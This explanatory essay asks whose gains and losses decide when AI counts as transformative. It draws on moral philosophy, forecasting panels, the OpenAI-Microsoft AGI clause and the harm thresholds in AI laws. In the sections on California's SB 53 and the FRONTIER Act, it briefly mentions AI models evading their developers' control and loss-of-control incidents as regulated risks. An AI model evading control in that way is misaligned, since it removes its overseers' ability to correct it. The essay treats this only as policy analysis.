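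Suppose AI translation cuts a translator's income from $60,000 to $35,000, while AI farming advice raises a labourer's from $3,000 to $3,300. The translator is the worst affected, but the labourer is the worst off both before and after. Judged by the lowest income alone, the result would be a 10% improvement, and the translator's loss would not count. By Scanlon's test, the translator has lost far more than the labourer has gained, but she still earns more than ten times as much, so her objection is weaker than the size of her loss suggests. Rawls also meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, such as its systems of property and tax, not for each new technology.

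Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, sets out a more flexible view, which he calls the priority view. Benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small one to the worse off. In an example he takes from Nagel, a family can move to a city, where their disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where their healthy child would flourish and gain more than the disabled child would in the city. The priority view favours the city unless the healthy child would lose too much.

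On this view, a person's claim depends on their absolute level. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. A labourer on $3,000 has the same claim whether or not her neighbours are rich, and whichever country she lives in. The priority view therefore covers the whole world. It combines everyone's outcomes, much as Atkinson's measure does, and gives no reason to track only one group. If equal percentage changes count equally at every income, for instance, the gains of six such labourers outweigh the loss of one translator.

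The priority view also avoids a problem with using inequality as an indicator. If a crash wiped out the fortunes of AI investors and helped nobody, inequality would fall. People who think inequality is bad in itself would have to call this an improvement in one respect, but people who hold the priority view would not. Parfit calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection.

Giving priority to the worse off leaves open whether that means people who are worse off now or over their whole lives. A graduate who cannot find office work at 23 may be poor today and comfortable at 50, while a clerk who loses her job at 58 may have had a secure life until then. Nagel and Rawls compare whole lives, while Parfit sets the choice aside by assuming that the same people in his examples are worse off either way. Comparing whole lives may be fairer, but nobody could finish the comparison for decades, which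 is far too late for a milestone.

### Can small gains add up?

The weakest premise in the argument for the worst-affected group is the ban on adding up different people's interests. Scanlon defended it in a later book with the case of Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought that rescuers should act at once, however many people were watching. In a blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubts that most people share this conviction.

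The ban is harder to defend when the competing losses are all serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of contractualism, the family of theories that includes Scanlon's, describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. If nobody can appeal to numbers, tossing a coin seems fairer than saving the five. Contractualists can reply that the lone swimmer's claim cancels out the claim of one of the five, and that tossing a coin would ignore the other four.

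That reply fails when the losses are unequal. In one of Parfit's cases, a woman and a million other people will all die at 30 unless they are helped. We can either let her live to 70 and do nothing for the others, or let everyone live to 35. She stands to lose 35 years and each of the others only five, so the ban favours letting her live to 70. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false.

Two more of Parfit's cases help explain why the ban seems attractive. If one woman faces 100 days of pain and many others face ten days each, most people would spare the woman, however many others there were. But if everyone faces 100 days, and we can spare either her all 100 or everyone ten, the ban still favours her, which again seems wrong. Parfit infers, in line with the priority view, that she has the stronger claim in the first case because she would be so much worse off than the others, and not because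 their claims cannot be added together.

A compromise allows smaller claims to add up if they are serious enough to compare with the largest one. Van Gils develops a version of this "Relevance View" in a thesis on Scanlon's theory. For the billion winners, it leads to the same result as the ban, since an extra $100 does not compare with a lost livelihood. But the 1% gain may be an average that includes some much larger gains. If the extra income saved one child's life for every 10,000 winners, it would save 100,000 children. Their claims would be at least as strong as the losers', so even a strict comparison of individuals would not favour the losers.

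The strict ban is therefore hard to defend. Scanlon's advice about where to look first is easier to defend, because anyone with a reasonable objection to a change is likely to be among those who do worst under it. This is a good reason to include the worst-affected group in every assessment, but a weak reason to let its losses alone determine the date when AI became transformative.

### How each view judges the case

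Applying the arguments to the billion winners and 100,000 losers gives these results.

| Measure | Is the change acceptable? | Is it transformative? |
|---|---|---|
| World total | Yes, since gains far exceed losses | No, since income rises by 0.12% |
| Priority view, applied worldwide | Yes, unless a lost dollar counts more than 125 times as much as a gained one | Not by any ordinary threshold |
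| One country's total | Depends on how many winners and losers live there | Depends on the country's size |
| Strongest individual complaint | Not without compensation | Yes, for the 100,000 |

If all the losers and none of the winners lived in a country of one million people, its income would fall by 8%. The same losses would lower the income of a country of 100 million by 0.08%. On Atkinson's scale, the losses would outweigh the gains only once ε reached a value between 4 and 5, which gives much more weight to the poor than the values of 1 and 2 in the earlier examples.

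The views disagree much less about compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Scanlon's Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong to let something very bad happen to someone when you could prevent it with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Eighty cents is a very slight sacrifice. Nagel could require the payment as a matter of justice if the winners and losers shared a state, and at least part of it as humanitarian aid if they did not. Moving money from winners to losers leaves world income unchanged, but anyone who cares about well-being would favour it, because a dollar does more for someone living on $2,000. The main obstacle is collecting the money, since only states have the power to tax, but this is a stronger argument for national action than for national measurement.

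People who lose a livelihood can also lose things that money does not replace, such as skills they were proud of. Some critics would answer that workers who ignored years of warnings have less to complain about, but for Scanlon that depends on whether they had a real opportunity to avoid the loss. A 30-year-old who turned down free and effective retraining had that opportunity, while a 58-year-old clerk in a town with no other employer did not, even if she had read many warnings.

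### Measures that are always on, or on too late

Almost any technology is transformative for someone. Video streaming put most video-rental shop owners out of business, but few people would compare it with the industrial revolution. If ruining one trade is enough, AI passed the milestone years ago, and "transformative" no longer distinguishes it from ordinary technical change.

A defender could set a minimum, such as 100,000 people losing half their income for two years. That would work in practice, but it would make the number of people matter again, which the ban on adding up was meant to prevent. A person in a ruined group of 90,000 has lost just as much as a person in one of 100,000. The defender would also have to list the groups in advance, because otherwise anyone could find a ruined group afterwards by drawing its boundaries narrowly enough.

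Another reply, closer to Scanlon, is that the milestone could depend on whether the losers still have an unanswered complaint. It would no longer be met once they had proper compensation and prospects. But the milestone would then measure unfairness, so AI that upended every working life on earth would never reach it if everyone were fully compensated.

A world measure has the opposite fault, because it may not register AI as transformative until the harm is past repair. If AI raised world income by 1% a year while 100,000 people a year lost their livelihoods to it, income would take 41 years to rise by half, and by then 4.1 million people would have lost their livelihoods. Supporters can reply that nobody has to wait for a milestone before helping, since a laid-off worker can claim unemployment benefit whether or not AI is transformative. That is a good answer where such benefits exist,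 but it does not help people in countries without them, or with harms that no payment could undo, such as a permanent loss of control. A lower threshold, or one based on what AI could do, would give more warning but also more false alarms.

National measures leave out people abroad. Their defenders can answer that everyone is covered if each country looks after its own residents. That would be reasonable if every state had the means and the will, but hardly any low-income country has published an AI strategy, and some governments persecute the people they are supposed to protect. Measuring country by country also separates a harm from its cause when the two occur in different places, as when a London firm closes its call centre in Manila.

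### Saying for whom

Another approach is to keep "transformative" as a descriptive word, always say for whom, and use ethics only to decide what to do. "AI is transformative" would then be incomplete, like "the station is nearby". A complete statement would specify the population, the indicator, the threshold and the date. For example, by July 2025 young Americans' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 15% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with other jobs. Singer, Nagel and Scanlon could all accept that figure and still disagree about whether the government should act on it.

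Pogge notes that moral theories can assess people's conduct, social institutions and states of the world, among other things. The argument for counting everyone is most convincing when applied to states of the world, while Nagel's argument concerns what institutions owe their members and Scanlon's concerns principles for conduct. Because they address different subjects, the three arguments conflict less than they appear to, and a single definition of "transformative" cannot serve them all.

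Seismologists give an earthquake a single magnitude, which reflects the energy it releases, and many intensities, which describe the shaking and damage in each place. A powerful earthquake under the ocean may hurt nobody while a weaker one under a city kills thousands, and seismologists can report both measures without a moral theory.

Using the worst-affected group as the measure could weaken the word "transformative". Karnofsky and others used it for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and "transformative for wedding photographers" would sound exaggerated. A high threshold would help. The handloom weavers' losses would meet it because they changed almost everything about how the weavers lived, but a bad year for photographers would not.

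The word "transformative" is harder to keep neutral once attention and money depend on it. Charles Taylor's *The Diversity of Goods*, an essay in the same volume as Scanlon's, questions the neutrality of the utilitarian rule that everyone's happiness counts equally. Taylor argues that the rule looks formal but expresses a deep moral conviction, which needs a defence like any other. The choice between a world total, a median and the losses of one group also expresses a moral conviction that needs a defence. A statistician who puts world output in the headline and call-centre jobs in an appendix may write nothing false, but she still influences whose troubles readers notice.

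"Famine" is a useful comparison. Under the classification that UN agencies and aid groups use, an area is in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. These conditions are factual and always refer to a particular place, but deciding how many people must be dying before the word applies is partly a moral judgment. A declaration also brings attention and money, so some governments resist one. Researchers later estimated that about half of the deaths in Somalia's famine came before the UN declared it in July 2011.

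A descriptive definition of transformative AI would have the same limit. Each figure could be accurate whatever the reader's values, but someone would still have to decide which groups to count and which figure to put first. Naming the group for whom AI is transformative at least makes those choices easy to challenge. Someone who reads that AI has transformed the work of young American programmers can ask about Filipino call-centre workers, which they would have no reason to do if they read only that "AI is not yet transformative". An agency could limit its influence by naming the groups in advance and publishing their figures alongside the national and world ones. If it also had to announce a single date, it would need to give moral reasons for its choice of population, because the figures alone could not justify it.

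## Who should judge that a milestone has been passed?

No body has recognised authority to announce that AI has become transformative. Forecasting panels, AI companies and governments already make similar judgments, but they see different evidence and have their own reasons to announce a milestone early, late or never. People harmed by a technology often notice its effects first, but they are badly placed to measure those effects across the world. The best judge therefore depends on the milestone, and it should not be anyone with a financial stake in the answer.

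### Expert panels

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

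The question also made the panel the judge. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These years assume that the panel reaches agreement this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

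This milestone would come late for most workers. If AI outperformed people in every office job except judge, the panel could not declare AGI, even if most clerks had lost their jobs. The cost test, like Cotra's condition about profitable use, depends on local wages, so the same system could pass in a rich country and fail in a poor one.

Panelists also placed AI on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of social impact, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040. But their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. Most of these experts would therefore expect AI to match electricity, the standard example of a transformative technology, well before they expect to declare AGI.

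The panel has tended to underestimate the pace of AI. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A proof produced with AI settled one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In the spring survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The best model had reached about three hours in early May. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, models would reach eight hours about five months later.

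A panel that is slow to predict a change could still be good at recognising one. In the United States, a committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, decides when recessions begin and end. It has no stake in the answer, and journalists and officials generally accept its dates. But the committee waits for reliable data. Employers had already cut more than a million jobs by December 2008, when it announced that a recession had begun a year earlier.

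A panel's membership could also shift the date of its verdict by years. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI judged that it had built AGI. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its 2019 contract with Microsoft used nearly the same words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

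The charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. Willison cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is easier to check, but it measures outcomes only for a handful of investors. A medical AI that saved millions of lives but was sold at cost would not have counted toward the milestone, while a very profitable advertising system might have reached it alone.

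In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to object. The panel could have blocked a premature declaration, but the published terms gave it no power to declare AGI if OpenAI did not. They also did not say who would choose the panel's members.

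The panel never had to rule. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was defunct.

Less than five months later, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there." He left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman may well have been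 sincere, but his statement did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft, and it brought the new model publicity.

Reports of the same launch gave different definitions of AGI. Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines it as systems generally smarter than humans. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that AGI once meant a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, whereas OpenAI's charter says "most". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already called a company awarding itself an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that he said this only months before signing the October 2025 deal.

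Companies have evidence that outsiders need. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a milestone called Automated Coder, which AI reaches when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody outside that company could assess this well. A company can supply such evidence without also judging whether the milestone has been passed.

### Governments

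Governments can compel companies to provide information, and their statistics offices already measure growth and employment. But they do not always review AI models openly. Forlini reports that, before release, OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government under a voluntary framework whose details are not public, and that Brockman declined to describe the process. Constantin notes that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market.

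These reviews concern the dangers of a particular model. For a milestone in growth or jobs, a government would more likely rely on its statistics office, and it might be tempted to interfere with figures it didn't like. In 2007, Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics agency. For years afterwards, official inflation was around 10% while most independent estimates were above 20%, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data. A government that had promised generous payments once AI displaced enough workers would similarly be tempted to undercount them. An independent statistics office would reduce this risk, but it would still count mainly its own country's residents.

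Americans trust companies least with decisions about AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Larger shares trusted governments and international bodies, and 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. The question was about running AI development, so people might answer differently if asked who should judge its effects.

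### What staff and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

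Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since many people at an AI company write software, which AI does very well. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to reason about the labour market in much the same way, but from different experiences of AI.

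*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that Anthropic's economic model converted the public's median answers into US growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the staff's into 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. Even 17.1% is well short of explosive growth. If the rest of the world grew by 3%, US growth at that rate would raise world growth to only about 7%.

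The survey cannot show which group forecasts better. Staff at AI companies know more about AI, but people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to join these companies, and many staff own shares in their employer. The survey does suggest that judges from different backgrounds will agree more easily on a milestone based on what AI can do now than on one based on what it will do.

Place also affects how people see AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In earlier surveys, Ipsos asked separately whether products and services using AI made people excited or nervous, so one person could say yes to both. Its online samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than the population, and would be unlikely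 to include a farmer without internet access.

Some surveys come closer to asking the public to judge. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 18% of US adults said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to do so within five years, and 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. If the milestone were a majority reporting a heavy influence, AI had not reached it by May 2026, but would by 2031 if respondents' expectations proved right. Even a heavy influence on daily routines could be a much smaller change than the industrial revolution.

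### Do people who bear the costs see more?

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of people at the bottom of a social order, because those at the top have less reason to question how it works. She called this "strong objectivity" because it requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as their data.

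In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Alison Wylie defends the more limited claim that oppressed people's position can give them evidence that others lack and a strong reason to pay attention to it. She denies that they automatically know better or that everyone in a group sees things the same way. One of her examples is Blanche White, a Black domestic worker in Barbara Neely's detective novels, who has to understand her employers very well while they hardly notice her.

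The Dutch benefits scandal supports Wylie's version. Parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud knew they were innocent, and some had been saying so for years when the national ombudsman took up their complaints in 2017. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A judge who had listened to the parents would have learned of the harm much sooner than one who waited for official figures. But the parents could not see how the authority had selected them. Only an investigation by the data protection regulator established that the authority had unlawfully used people's nationality.

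One objection is that affected people disagree. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Their jobs might explain some of this gap, but politics probably explains much of it. People in the same trade can disagree too. A skilled Indian weaver whose designs still sold well would have judged British cotton differently from a neighbour who made plain cloth. Wylie can accept this, because she does not expect a group to have a single view, but a judge who consults the group still has to decide whom to believe.

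Local knowledge is also not enough to judge changes across the world economy. A call-centre worker in Manila may know that her employer has stopped replacing people who leave, months before it appears in any statistic. But she cannot tell whether gross world product is growing by 3% or 10%, or whether other firms are hiring.

For some dangers, nobody has anything to report until it is too late. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Asking people about their sunburn at the time would not have revealed the danger, and scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. A permanent loss of control over AI could be similar, in that only technical tests could give a useful warning.

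These objections count against making affected people the only judges, which neither Harding nor Wylie proposes. Affected people's reports are most useful for harms they experience directly, such as lost contracts or false accusations. Anthropic's survey of Claude users, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), found that workers in more exposed jobs and people early in their careers worried more about losing work to AI. Their worries fit the payroll evidence, though some respondents may have been repeating the news. The survey left out anyone who did not use Claude, including people harmed by AI they never chose to use.

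### Who chooses the milestone?

Even a fair judge can only apply the milestone that someone else has chosen. In a related criticism, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* that talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus, because people use the word for quite different goals. They add that it makes choices about what AI is for look purely technical, and excludes many communities and fields of research from making them. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, with wider participation in setting them.

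The Institute's definition of AGI is specific, so it avoids the first problem. But it covers only non-physical tasks in occupations, and the definition in OpenAI's charter covers only "economically valuable work". Neither gives much weight to unpaid care for children or elderly parents. Women do about three-quarters of this care, according to the International Labour Organization. An AI system could meet either definition without reducing the time a woman spends caring for her father.

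Wider participation has drawbacks. Someone has to choose who speaks for call-centre workers or farmers, and a long list of goals makes it easier for a company to pick one that suits it. Consultation would also be slow, although it could happen before anyone needed a verdict. Affected groups could help choose the indicators and submit evidence that AI had reached a milestone, and an independent panel with access to company and government data could then decide. The panel would still need members from several countries.

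## Whose harm sets off today's AI rules?

As written, the main American AI laws count a death in Nigeria the same as a death in the United States. But they also set a threshold in dollars of property damage, which is much easier to reach where property is expensive. The European Union's law mainly covers effects inside the Union. None of these laws is triggered by economic growth or unemployment, so AI could transform an economy without setting off any of them.

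Each law contains governance triggers, which are thresholds that require a specified response when crossed, such as a report to a regulator. An impact trigger depends on what has already happened, such as how many people have died. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, or on a stand-in for that, such as the amount of computing used to train it.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that has a "significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Read literally, harm counts only if it affects the market of the 27 member states. Article 1 supports that reading, since it says the Act aims to protect people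 from harmful effects of AI "in the Union". If terrorists used a model to start an epidemic in West Africa, a lawyer could still argue that the risk qualified, but would have to show how it affected Europe.

Regulators rarely need to settle this, because the Act also has a capability trigger. A model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train falls under the extra duties unless its developer persuades the European Commission that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer calculations, using criteria that include reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it.

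A model with two million business customers in India and 5,000 in Europe would not meet that test. The test also counts each business as one user, however many people it employs or serves. The Act also lists the number of registered individual users as a criterion but sets no figure for it.

Companies with models in this category must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. An incident is serious if even one person dies or suffers serious harm to their health, so the Act has no minimum number of victims like those in American laws. People outside Europe also benefit from the Act's safety duties, because a company that makes a model safer for Europeans will usually sell the same model elsewhere.

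### California and New York

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

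- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the first figure at more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

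Neither definition limits where the victims live or where the property is, so harm abroad appears to count. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, but this does not restrict where the victims are. California courts usually presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. That presumption should matter less for SB 53, because the law regulates what companies plan, publish and report, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that it covers only about five to eight companies, most of them based in California.

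SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", an exception that affects foreigners in particular. If the US military used a model in a lawful operation abroad that killed 200 civilians, the deaths would not count. The exception applies inside the United States too, but the federal government is much more likely to use lethal force on that scale overseas. The EU AI Act also excludes military uses, whichever government is responsible.

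California's reporting thresholds are lower than its definition of catastrophic risk suggests. If a loss of control over a model causes even one death or bodily injury, the company must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours. The law does not specify whether police in Manila would qualify if the people in danger live there.

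Companies may also be slower to discover harm in poor countries. In 2021 the World Health Organization estimated that about four in ten deaths worldwide went unregistered, and nine in ten in its African region. California's form for reporting AI incidents must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It need not ask where the victims lived. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of these reports, but the summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may not show which populations AI has harmed.

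Laws like SB 53 require harm to come from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up gradually. More than 200,000 British handloom weavers lost over half their real pay without any one event that would count under such a law. The list of dangerous acts also excludes other harms. If a medical AI trained on European patients gave fatal advice in hundreds of Nigerian clinics, it would not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded anyone's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, dropped the single-incident condition. That would make it easier to count repeated thefts or cyberattacks, but not lost wages.

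### Bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models were before Congress in early December 2026. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, uses California's figures of more than 50 people harmed and more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, so investors' losses in a market crash would not count toward the $1 billion.

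The July bill has broader impact triggers than California's SB 53. It makes any loss of control over a model reportable, while SB 53 requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. These three treat everyone alike because they don't depend on the number of victims or the value of their property.

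The same bill also requires a company to reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. This test does not specify who must benefit. A model that brought small gains to a billion people could pass even if most of the danger fell on one region, which is the kind of trade Scanlon's theory rules out.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes her version as the least prescriptive of three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Of the other two, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Both of these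 rely largely on capability triggers, since officials would judge a model before the public could use it.

A law's stated purpose can influence which dangers an official considers serious enough to block a model. Representative Jay Obernolte promised that the FRONTIER Act would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A bill from the previous year, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is meant to help Congress "safeguard American citizens". Among the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Sara Jacobs refers to Americans' safety, while Don Beyer hopes for a safer future "for the country and the world", according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*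 (2026). An official could reasonably read Beyer's words as covering a model that endangered only people in Bangladesh, and Obernolte's as leaving that danger to someone else.

### Companies' thresholds

Some companies have set much higher thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, gave almost the same figures as examples of catastrophe. The companies act before harm on that scale occurs. They test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a set level.

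In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft set the threshold for blocking a model at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the same harm figures, so the difference in strength must come from other provisions, such as those on who assesses a model and what the government can do about it.

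| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold of harm | Where the harm must occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No fixed figure for systemic risk | Must affect the Union market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Not stated |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Same as California | Not stated |
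| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law, since revised | Same as California | Not stated |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Company policy | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

### What a billion dollars measures

The American thresholds count harm in two ways. The 50-person test weights everyone equally, while the $1 billion test gives more weight to people with more property. Karnofsky's definition has the same structure, since it counts either jobs or wages.

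One billion dollars is about 0.003% of the annual GDP of the United States, or what the country produces in roughly a quarter of an hour. It is two-fifths of the annual GDP of The Gambia, a low-income country of about 2.5 million people that produced about $2.5 billion in 2024. Damage on that scale in the United States would come to more than $12 trillion. Nearly any low-income country could lose a full year's output without reaching OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars.

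The dollar damage from a disaster depends heavily on property values. The Northridge earthquake of 1994 killed about 60 people in the Los Angeles area and did about $20 billion of property damage. The Haiti earthquake of 2010 probably killed more than 100,000 people. It destroyed about 105,000 homes and damaged about 200,000 more, but an official assessment put the physical damage at only $4.3 billion. Measured by property damage, Northridge was almost five times worse. A disaster a fifth as destructive as Haiti's would have destroyed about 21,000 homes but caused less than $1 billion in physical damage.

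The 50-person test would cover any disaster that killed on that scale, wherever it happened. The bias therefore matters most for harm that leaves people alive and uninjured, such as theft. An AI system that stole $20,000 from each victim would reach $1 billion after 50,000 victims. If it stole $200 from each, it would reach $1 billion only after five million victims, even if $200 was all that most of them had saved. The second theft would probably cause more hunger and more missed medical treatment, but those effects are hard to trace to one incident.

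A dollar figure is practical because insurers and courts already value property, and a company can estimate fairly quickly whether it has crossed the threshold. The figure also suits a state legislature that is mainly worried about losses to its own residents. But SB 53 does not limit the test to Californians' property, so the same amount applies in countries where a house costs $400,000 and in countries where one costs $10,000.

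Inflation of 3% a year would cut the real value of the $1 billion threshold by about a quarter in ten years. California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to review regularly whether $1 billion is still the right amount, or whether it was ever right for the Gambia.

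### Choosing which dangers to test for

Capability triggers seem to avoid the question of whose harm counts. A model that can help design a deadly virus has that ability whether the first victims would live in Oslo or Kinshasa, and a count of training calculations does not depend on who might be harmed. Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt, so they do not have to compare a death in one place with damage in another. For dangers that could spread worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic, these triggers are in fact largely neutral.

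For other dangers, the choice of what to test affects whose harm counts. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be added to the list, a risk must meet several conditions, including that its harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow loss of call-centre work in Manila would probably not meet that condition, however many people it affected. The condition makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model next week, because the company can respond to slower harms later. But workers cannot rely on a later response if no company or government has promised one.

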